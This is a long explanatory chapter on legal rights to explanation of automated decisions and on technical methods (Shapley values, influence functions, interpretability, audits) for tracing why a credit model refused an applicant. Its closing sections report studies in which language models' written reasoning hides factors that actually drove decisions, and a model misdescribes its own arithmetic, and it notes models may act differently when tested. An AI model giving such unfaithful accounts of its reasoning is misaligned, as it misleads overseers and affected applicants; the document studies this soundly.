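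### Proposed changes to Article 22, and the AI Act's own right

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that they would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the same decision. The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have disliked the structural change too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists it among the deletions in an early Council text. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to have its own in February. Article 22 and the right to reasons remain unchanged until the two agree.

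Article 86 of the AI Act covers people whom the GDPR may not cover. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the article would still apply to the lender despite the loan officer's signature.

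On the other hand, Article 86 entitles her to the main elements of the *decision*, which may be less than an account of how the model reached 38%. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Applicants probably cannot use it before 2 December 2027, because it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which the 2026 amendment postponed.

### Credit notices in the United States

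American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender must give this "adverse-action notice" whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so nobody has to determine whether the decision was "solely automated". If the refusal is based on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant how to get a copy and dispute mistakes.

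The reasons can be very short. Regulation B's official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender choose the reasons in different ways, such as by picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose people who just qualify for the invented lender's loans average three years in their jobs, while all applicants average nine. The applicant with the 38% estimate has been in her job for five years, which is above the first average and below the second. "Time in current job" would then be a reason for her refusal under the second method but not the first, although the model and her file are the same.

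In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. It added that ticking the nearest box on a sample form is not enough if the box does not match the real reason. An agency can withdraw guidance like this without changing the law, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and neither has an exception for models that are hard to explain.

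### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 is due to extend notices to employment, housing, insurance and the other fields it lists from 1 January 2027. It replaces the 2024 act and drops much of it. GLACIS (2026), a compliance company's guide, says the removed parts include the duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, compulsory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Those duties would have made deployers look for faults across all their decisions. The new law relies more on individuals to notice that something went wrong in their own case.

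Colorado's new law requires a deployer to first give notice that it uses an automated system, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data. The 2024 act would have required the principal reasons for the decision too. The new law does not require them in the notice, though the attorney general, who must issue rules by 1 January 2027, may clarify what the notice has to contain. Federal law already entitles credit applicants to reasons, and a lender can combine the two notices, but a rejected tenant or job applicant may learn only that a score played a part.

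The loan applicant can also have incorrect personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She could get "two missed payments" changed to one, but to challenge the 38% itself she would have to ask for the act's "meaningful human review". The deployer owes her that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that makes thousands of small loans will be tempted to argue that reviewing one costs more than the loan would earn. If the lender makes that argument, she cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

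### The invented lender's notice

The lender could write one notice that covers the federal reasons, Colorado's description and the Court of Justice's "different result" account. Without the standard paragraphs on discrimination law and the credit bureau's address, it might read as follows:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer model estimated a 38% chance that you would not repay, and we normally refuse applications above 25%. A loan officer considered the estimate together with your application and made the decision. The main reasons for the estimate were that you missed two payments in the past year and that 40% of your income goes on debt. With one missed payment and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 21%, and we would normally have lent to you. With 16% of your income going on debt, or with eight years in your current job, it would have been just under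 25%. The missed payments come from a credit bureau's file and the other facts from your application. You can ask for your data, correct mistakes, and have the decision reviewed by someone with the power to change it. If you ask, we will tell you the model's name, version and developer.

Most lenders send less than this, and the applicant could act on it. If she missed only one payment, she knows which fact to dispute and that it decided the outcome. This is close to what Vredenburgh's informed self-advocacy requires. But she does not learn which company reported the second missed payment to the bureau, or whether a data reseller mixed up two people with the same name.

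She also does not learn whether 38% is a good estimate. The lender does not have to tell her how many past borrowers with that figure defaulted, or whether it ever tested the model on people like her. The seasonal fruit picker, for example, would learn from her notice that "time in current job" was a reason and that 15 months in the job would have brought her estimate just under the line. But her job ends every autumn, and the lender's real mistake was to use a model fitted to permanent employees. The notice would give her no reason to suspect this, even though it is clearly written and describes the formula accurately.

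The "different result" paragraph changes one fact and holds the rest fixed, which people often cannot do. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan described this weakness in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). For example, if the applicant takes a better-paid job so that debt takes only 25% of her income, her years in the job fall to zero and her estimate rises from 38% to 53%. The lender also chooses which changes to mention, and it may refit the model before she applies again. For the big model with several hundred trees, the lender would need a second program to find the reasons, and that program may not accurately report what the model did.

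### What deployers receive

A deployer can know almost as little about a system as the people it makes decisions about. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court was willing to accept very little disclosure. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's developer treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the scores were calculated.

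The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required future scores to come with written warnings to judges that the method was proprietary, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, that some studies had raised concerns about minority defendants, and that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

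These warnings alert a judge to the tool's opacity but do not reduce it. She cannot tell whether the lack of a Wisconsin study means she should discount a high score slightly or ignore it. The warnings are still better than none, because they identify a gap in the evidence that someone could fill.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires much more of developers. They must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions that state:

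- the purpose the system is meant for, and foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm
- how accurate it is, and on what measures the developer tested it
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups, and what data it needs or learned from
- what human oversight it requires, and any features that help to explain its output

This could have prevented the lender's mistake with the fruit pickers. If the instructions had said that the developer fitted and tested the model on permanent employees, the manager opening the farming branch would have had a clear reason to test it again first. The lender would also have learned that the formula uses years rather than months. The developer could disclose both facts without publishing its code.

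Colorado's version takes effect eleven months before the EU's and requires less disclosure. Developers must describe intended uses, known harmful uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and how to monitor the system and review its decisions. Accuracy figures are not on the list. A developer may withhold protected information but must tell the deployer that it has done so.

Both laws reduce the secrecy between developer and deployer. They do less about the gap between how a model works and how people reason, since a deployer can know precisely how accurate a model is and still not know why it refused one applicant. They also depend on the developer to test its system and report the results honestly. A developer that never checked how its model treats seasonal workers has no known limitation to report on that point, and the lender has to trust the developer's instructions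 unless someone independent can inspect the system.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors with the least access can only query a system and read its answers. Those with access to the model's internals can also examine and change its parameters. Those with the fullest access can also see the documents, data and code related to the model and interview the people who built and use it.

An auditor can learn a lot about a simple model by querying it. The lender's short formula contains four unknown numbers, so an auditor who knew its general form could recover all of them from four well-chosen queries with unrounded answers. Queries are also enough to run the test of submitting the same application twice with different addresses.

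The lender's big model is harder to audit. Suppose a fault affects one applicant in 10,000. An auditor who tries 1,000 random applications has about a 10% chance of including an affected applicant, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the auditor must recognise that the answer is wrong. Someone with access to the decision trees could search them directly for branches that use an applicant's address or make little sense.

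Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors limited to queries can test only the inputs they think of, and that explanations built from queries alone can mislead. With access to a model's internals, auditors can search for inputs that make it fail by using its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. They can also retrain the model slightly to check for abilities it does not normally display. This matters most for language models, which may behave differently when they detect a test.

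Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. In the lender's case, this may be the most valuable access. An auditor would find the months-for-years error by comparing the lender's files with the developer's instructions. Asking the developer whose loans it had used for training would take five minutes and expose the problem with the fruit pickers.

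The argument against query-only audits is convincing only for audits that find nothing, and a lender should not be able to use such an audit to advertise its model as sound. If auditors do find discrimination through queries, the finding is valid regardless of what else they could not see. Access to internals also has limits, since nobody can yet inspect a language model's seven billion parameters and determine everything it might do. Access removes the secrecy, but only part of the opacity that comes from learning.

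### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk that could spread across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can use source code and other technical means as well as an ordinary query interface. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that refuse access or break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

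These powers cover the language model the lender might use to read bank statements, but not its credit model, which has a single purpose. National authorities will supervise the credit model when the high-risk rules apply, and for a regulated bank this will normally be its financial supervisor. The Act gives them access to documentation and to training and testing data. They can see source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess whether the system complies and tests based on the data and documents have not settled this. That order resembles Mann and colleagues' advice to deal with concealment before attempting anything harder.

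The United States has no equivalent right of inspection for general-purpose models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the arrangement is in practice a licensing system, partly because the government has used export controls to make one developer withdraw models. Officials may therefore have more influence than "voluntary" suggests, but developers cannot look up what they must disclose, and the public cannot tell what the government examined.

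Regulators can obtain information that companies keep secret and hire people who can read code, so they can reduce more of the opacity than anyone else outside the developer. But officials who inspect a model have a duty of confidentiality, so they often can't share what they learn. A loan applicant may never hear that the regulator supervising her lender had doubts about the model.

### Trade secrets, gaming and notices that nobody uses

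Developers object that disclosure gives away their work. This is a reasonable worry, because the short formula contains only four numbers, and four applicants who compared their data and exact scores could usually reconstruct it. Rounding the scores would make this harder, and a bigger model would be much safer. But the objection applies mainly to publication. A regulator under a duty of confidentiality can see the whole model without exposing it to competitors, and Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms or controlled interfaces for auditors. The *Dun & Bradstreet* procedure handles the remaining conflicts case by case. Colorado instead lets the deployer decide whether to withhold a trade secret, as long as it tells the affected person that it has done so, which leaves that person with little information to use in a challenge.

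A second worry is that people who know the rules will game them. Whether that is bad depends on the factor. An applicant who learns that missed payments count against her may start paying on time, which is what the lender wants. If she learns that the model rewards a certain phrase in the application form, she can add it without becoming any less likely to default. A factor that is easy to fake is a poor basis for refusing people, and secrecy protects it only until applicants find out about it. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where the person reading the explanation may be the fraudster. Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention from its definition of a consequential decision, and does not require any disclosure that would compromise a fraud programme required by law.

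The strongest objection is that hardly anyone will use the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that compulsory disclosure regularly fails because people do not read it, do not understand it or cannot act on it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale applied a similar criticism to algorithms, warning that a right to an explanation can make a company look accountable while burdening people who lack the time or expertise to challenge it. The years CK spent in court support that warning.

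Better drafting solves part of this problem. Most people can do nothing with "length of residence", but an applicant who reads "with one missed payment, we would normally have lent to you" knows what to check. Better drafting does not help people who never open the letter, or the fruit picker, whose letter contains no mistake. Notices can also be useful to people other than their recipients. A supervisor who collected a year of refusals from the farming branch would repeatedly see "time in current job" given as a reason, and could ask the lender whether it had ever tested the model on people whose jobs end with the harvest.

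## What caused the output

A lender that gives "missed payments" as the main reason for refusing a loan is making a causal claim. We can check such a claim with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the output would have been different if this factor had been different and everything else had stayed the same. If so, the factor is what lawyers call a *but-for cause*. Causal attribution is the search for factors that pass this test or a refined version of it.

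The test is easier to apply to software than to most events, because software can be rerun with one input changed. A lender can delete the late payments from a copy of an applicant's file and run the model again. The result shows only whether those entries caused the score, not whether late payments make people default or how the entries got into the file.

### Where the cause may lie

An overseer has six places to look:

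- *The input.* The applicant's file may contain a fact, or a mistake, that changed the result.
- *Instructions and retrieved documents.* A language model also receives the lender's standing instructions and any documents that the software looks up for it, such as a page of lending policy. An outdated page can change the answer.
- *The training data.* With different past loans, the developer would have ended up with a different model.
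- *The internal mechanism.* Some part of the model carried the influence of the input to the output, for instance a group of decision trees that all ask about the applicant's address.
- *The software version.* An update may have changed the model or the code that prepares its inputs.
- *Chance.* A language model may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next.

A refusal can have but-for causes in several of these places at once. The late payment on the file is one, and the past loans from which the model learned to penalise late payments may be another. It therefore helps to decide what might have gone wrong before asking for "the" cause. An easy first step is to rerun the current system on the stored input. If a scoring model returns a different number, the software has changed since the decision. A language model's answer could also differ by chance, and it takes many runs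 to tell whether it did.

### One refusal with two causes

Suppose the lender's big model refuses an applicant who has late payments and a short tenancy, meaning that she moved into her home only a few months ago. An engineer runs the model on four versions of her file that differ in nothing else:

| | Long tenancy | Short tenancy |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 10% | 14% |
| Late payments | 20% | 40% |

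Her real file scored 40%, and the lender refuses applicants who score above 25%. She would have scored 14% without the late payments, or 20% with a longer tenancy. Either change would have reversed the refusal, so the late payments and the short tenancy are each a but-for cause of it.

Removing the late payments lowers her risk by 26 points, and removing the short tenancy lowers it by 20. These reductions total 46 points, but the two facts together raised her risk by only 30, from 10% to 40%. Alone, the late payments add 10 points and the short tenancy adds 4. The other 16 appear only when both facts are present. Removing either fact takes away all 16, so the total counts them twice.

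The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose late payments alone would have given 30% and a short tenancy alone 28%, each enough for a refusal. Removing either one would still leave a refusal, so neither is a but-for cause, although together they are the whole reason for it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the definition in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the pair of facts is the cause and each fact is part of it, because changing only one would not reverse the result. An applicant in this position who corrects only one entry and reapplies will be refused again.

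Another difficult case is preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without her throw, yet her throw was the cause. The same thing happens at a lender if a fraud filter rejects an application that the credit model would have refused a moment later. Halpern's solution is to hold other facts at their actual values. The credit model issued no refusal. If we keep that fixed and remove the fraud filter's rejection, nothing rejects the application, so the filter was the cause.

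### Sharing out the thirty points

The lender may also want to know how much each fact contributed. The removal figures cannot serve as shares because they add up to more than the total increase in risk. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply it to a model, we start from the baseline, add the facts one at a time and note how much each one raises the risk. These amounts depend on the order, so we average each fact's amount over all possible orders.

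If the late payments come first, they add 10 points and the short tenancy then adds 20. If the short tenancy comes first, it adds 4 and the late payments then add 26. Averaging the two orders gives the late payments 18 points (the average of 10 and 26) and the short tenancy 12 (the average of 20 and 4), which add up to 30.

The general formula for the share of factor i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

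Here n is the number of factors, S is a group of factors that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are present. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors it is always 1/2:

late payments: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 14) = 18

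short tenancy: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 12

Shapley proved that only this rule meets certain reasonable conditions, for example that the shares add up to the total and that a factor with no effect gets nothing. The exact calculation becomes impossible for large models, since 300 inputs form 2³⁰⁰ groups. General-purpose programs therefore estimate the values from a sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such programs.

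The 18 points are a bookkeeping allocation to the late payments, and neither adding nor removing those payments changes the risk by that amount in this example. An applicant who wants to know how much her risk would change if she got the late payments struck from her record needs the 26-point figure.

### Why "the main reason" depends on the baseline and the method

The shares of 18 and 12 come from comparing the applicant with someone who has neither problem. The lender could instead compare the applicant with people it barely approved. If the comparison is with someone who has late payments and a long tenancy, who scores 20%, the short tenancy accounts for the entire 20-point difference. If it is with someone who has a clean record and a short tenancy, who scores 14%, the late payments account for all 26 points. Both people would get a loan, so both are reasonable comparisons, and the lender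 can make either fact the main reason by choosing between them.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit files to measure how much this choice matters. They explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they switched from a random 50 to the 50 whom the model treated most like the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. They picked out one case because the change was especially large. The applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit. In the comparison with the random group, the overdue account explained the whole gap in scores and credit use explained none of it. Everyone in the similar group also had an overdue account, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became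 the main reason.

The method also affects the shares. With only two factors, it changes their size but not their order. Late payments lead by 6 points whether we add, remove or average. With more factors the order can change, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows for a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The paper's example uses log-odds, the scale of z in the lender's short formula. A short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to z, but only in combination. Overdue debts add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the file.

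Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting facts, so a notice with room for two reasons lists overdue debts and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower z by 4, more than correcting either listed fact. If that figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking facts by the effect of removing them is also incomplete, because it gives no weight to facts that overdetermine a refusal. US law requires a lender to state its principal reasons but doesn't settle how to divide a joint effect.

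The same numbers show why it is hard to verify that an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly represents what the model did. One common test removes the facts in the explanation and measures how far the score falls. Another keeps only those facts and measures how much of the score remains. Suppose one program gives "credit use" as the only reason for this refusal, and another gives only "overdue debts". The removal test ranks credit use higher, by 4 to 3. The other test ranks overdue debts higher, by 3 to 0, because credit use has no effect by itself. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three widely used tests can contradict one another in this way. They argue that the tests check different claims, and that anyone who uses one has to justify it for their purpose. A vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor says which test it used.

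Even "removing" a fact needs a definition. A program can replace the fact with the value from a comparison applicant, or average the model's output over people who share the applicant's other facts. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that averaging can give shares to inputs the model never uses, if they correlate with inputs it does use. They fitted a simple diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and all seven got a share. An auditor who relied on averaging could accuse a lender of scoring people by postcode when its model doesn't use the postcode.

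*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that Shapley values and many other attribution methods also give weight to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. For example, a credit card balance may depend on the day of the month when the bank reported it. The day doesn't predict default by itself, but a model can use it to correct the balance. It is right to give the day weight as a cause of the score, since a different day would have produced a different score. But that weight would mislead an applicant who took the day as a reason she is a bad risk.

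### Disagreement and impossibility

Shapley values are one kind of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its part in an output. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. LIME, a popular program, tries many small variations of the input and fits a simple formula to the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to data scientists in an online study. In 86% of responses, participants either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

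Attributions can also differ between models that are equally good. *Signal or noise?* trained neural networks to classify heart traces, varying only the random seed. The networks all performed well, but their attributions had a correlation of only about 0.52. The networks may have learned to use different parts of the trace, so the attribution method isn't necessarily at fault. If a lender refits its model on the same loans, the reasons in its letters could change.

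*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit on methods whose numbers add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, and which treat factors separately when they don't interact. SHAP is one such method, and Integrated Gradients, which is popular for neural networks, is another. If the model could be any that an ordinary neural network can represent, someone who sees only these numbers has no way of predicting how the output would respond to a small change in an input's present value that is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

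The attributions must add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline, so if a model has only one input, that input's attribution equals the difference. If the output for three late payments is 40% and the baseline average is also 40%, the attribution is zero, whether the output is rising steeply, falling or flat at that point.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether the attributions could be used to tell which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

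The theorem means that with a flexible model, the lender can't use the 18 and 12 to tell an applicant what a smaller change would do. It doesn't make them wrong as shares. It also doesn't cover very simple models, such as the lender's short formula. Anyone who knows the baseline can work out that formula's weights from the Shapley shares of z.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model until one has the answer. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to find out with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to any of ten pixels. A credit model needs far fewer, because late payments come in whole numbers and a dozen reruns cover every realistic value. The main complication is that some inputs depend on each other. A credit balance, a credit limit and the share of the limit in use can't vary separately, so Sudjianto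 and Burakov replace all three together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) likewise recommends attributing outputs to groups of inputs when inputs are correlated.

### Tracing an output to training data

Sometimes every entry in the file is right and the model still responds to it badly. The fruit picker's 30% came from a model that had learned only from people in permanent jobs. The overseer then wants to know what the model would have returned if the developer had trained it on different loans. The direct test is to change the training data, refit the model and compare the outputs. This is practical for a credit model, which a developer can usually refit in hours at most, but refitting a large language model once can cost many millions of dollars.

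Influence functions estimate the result without refitting. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Fitting makes a model's average error on the training records as small as possible, and if we take out one record, the best parameters shift slightly. An influence function estimates that shift, and how it would change the output for a particular applicant:

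change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(r)

Here n is the number of training records. ∇L(r) measures how the error on the removed record r changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average error curves around the current parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the parameter shifts larger where the curve is flatter. ∇f(x) measures how the output for applicant x changes with each parameter.

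The simplest model gives everyone the same estimate, the average default rate. With 1,000 past loans and 100 defaults, the estimate is 10%. With squared error, the formula predicts that removing one defaulted loan will lower the estimate by 0.09 percentage points. Refitting gives 99 out of 999, or 9.91%, so the prediction is right. If we remove all 100 defaulted loans, the refitted estimate is 0%, but adding up 100 predictions of 0.09 points gives a fall of only 9 points, to 1%.

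One record in a large dataset rarely changes a decision, so overseers will mostly want to know about groups, such as all the loans from one branch. The influence-function approximation is less accurate for groups. It also takes a lot of computation, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that makes 49 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used a compressed approximation of the Hessian on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share the output's ideas rather than its wording.

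Nobody could check those results by retraining such large models, and checks on smaller networks have been discouraging. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates' accuracy depends heavily on the network's depth, width and training. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that the estimates often fail to match the results of retraining from scratch. They better match what would happen to a model that stays close to its present parameters. The method also assumes a smooth error curve, which the lender's decision trees don't have, so the developer would do better to refit that model without the suspect loans.

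### Tracing an answer to its sources

If a language model tells an applicant that payments missed over two years ago don't count, the statement may come from a policy page that the software placed in the prompt, or from the model's training. The lender can easily test whether it came from the page by deleting the page and asking again. *ContextCite* (2024), by Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Harshay Shah and colleagues, tests many sources at once. The program deletes random selections of sentences from the prompt, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each sentence a weight. Like any feature attribution, this can go wrong when sources overlap, because deleting one of two pages that contain the same rule doesn't change the answer.

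Many systems cite their sources, but a citation is part of the model's output. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Newer systems may do better. Even when a cited page supports a sentence, it may not have caused it, since the model may generate the sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page that agrees.

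Tracing an answer to training text is harder, and for most commercial models only the developer has the text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data, released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words within seconds for passages that match the output exactly. A match shows that the model could have seen the words, but the model might have given the same answer without that passage, because a stock phrase may occur thousands of times and a fact may also appear elsewhere in different words.

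### Tracing causes inside the model

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to identify how a model's components work together to produce its predictions. Researchers record the activity inside a model during a run and guess what some of it represents. They then apply the but-for test inside the model by changing that activity and letting the run continue. If the output changes as they expected, the activity was one of its causes.

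Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity representing Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. They also had the model add 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one instead of these two paths.

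This took a great deal of work. The team first built a simplified replacement for parts of the model, then traced causes through it. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers used such replacements because most believed that individual neurons, the basic units of a network, mix unrelated concepts. Two publications from autumn 2026 challenge that belief. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we count positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

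If this is true of other models, researchers can trace causes through the model itself and avoid the errors of a replacement model. They would still have to work out how thousands of neurons together produce a loan refusal. For now, the method is more useful for suggesting hidden factors than for explaining individual decisions. For example, an engineer who finds neurons that respond to an applicant's religion can then rerun the model with the religion changed.

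### Whether written reasoning names the causes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a causal standard for judging whether this reasoning explains the answer. The reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written steps. If some of the influence bypasses those steps, they can look sensible and still leave out the deciding factor.

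*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in decisions much like the invented lender's. The researchers gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and ran similar tests on hiring and university admissions. Another language model read 30 of the applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as gender, religion or a formal tone. For each factor, the software wrote two versions of an application, meant to differ only in that factor, and the researchers looked for pairs in which the decision changed. They counted a factor as a hidden influence if the changes favored one version significantly more often than the other and the model gave the factor as a justification in no more than 30% of those pairs.

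Changing one sentence about religion moved the loan approval rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants from minority religions. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and a minor problem in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in the loan task without citing gender. The researchers checked their method by planting 40 secret biases in one model, and the method found 34.

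The 12.4% may understate how often the models named the real cause, because many of the flips probably came from chance or accidents of wording, and a model that doesn't mention religion in such a case has left nothing out. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Even if religion caused only the surplus of about 90 flips, and every mention of religion fell among those 90, the model would still have named the real cause less than half the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to help. One reasoning model left about as many factors unmentioned as a sister model without that training.

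Results also depend on what counts as naming a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a factor as mentioned even if the model said it was irrelevant. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests models by slipping hints into questions, counts a hint as named only if the reasoning relies on it. Results also depend on whether the reader sees the model's preliminary reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A reader who saw only the final answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases. Developers may be able to train models to be more open about what influenced their answers. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained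 with its method names the hint that changed its answer, while a model trained with an earlier method does not.

### What a rerun can settle

An overseer can settle any claim of the form "with this fact changed, the score would have been 14%" by rerunning the scoring model once, provided that the lender kept the exact input and software version. A claim that the applicant's address made no difference to her score is just as easy to test. Testing a claim that the model *never* uses people's addresses requires many applicants' files, and the claim could still be misleading if other inputs, such as the name of a local employer, reveal where they live.

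With a language model, the overseer has to compare frequencies. Suppose the model refuses an application in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 after someone deletes a sentence about the applicant's religion. The sentence raised the chance of refusal by about 30 percentage points. Of every 70 refusals with the sentence, at least 30 would not have happened without it, but the applicant can't prove that hers was one of them. This is another reason to use the model only to extract facts and leave the decision to a fixed formula.

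Rerunning a model with changed inputs can refute an account of its reasoning more easily than confirm it. If the written reasons mention only income and debt, but changing the applicant's religion reliably changes the answer, the account is incomplete. If religion makes no difference, the account may still omit a factor that nobody thought to vary. Testing claims about training data requires retraining the model. The developer of a credit model can do this if a regulator asks, but no outsider can do it for a commercial language model. Reruns also can't establish which of two but-for causes was the main one until someone chooses a baseline and a rule for dividing their joint effect.

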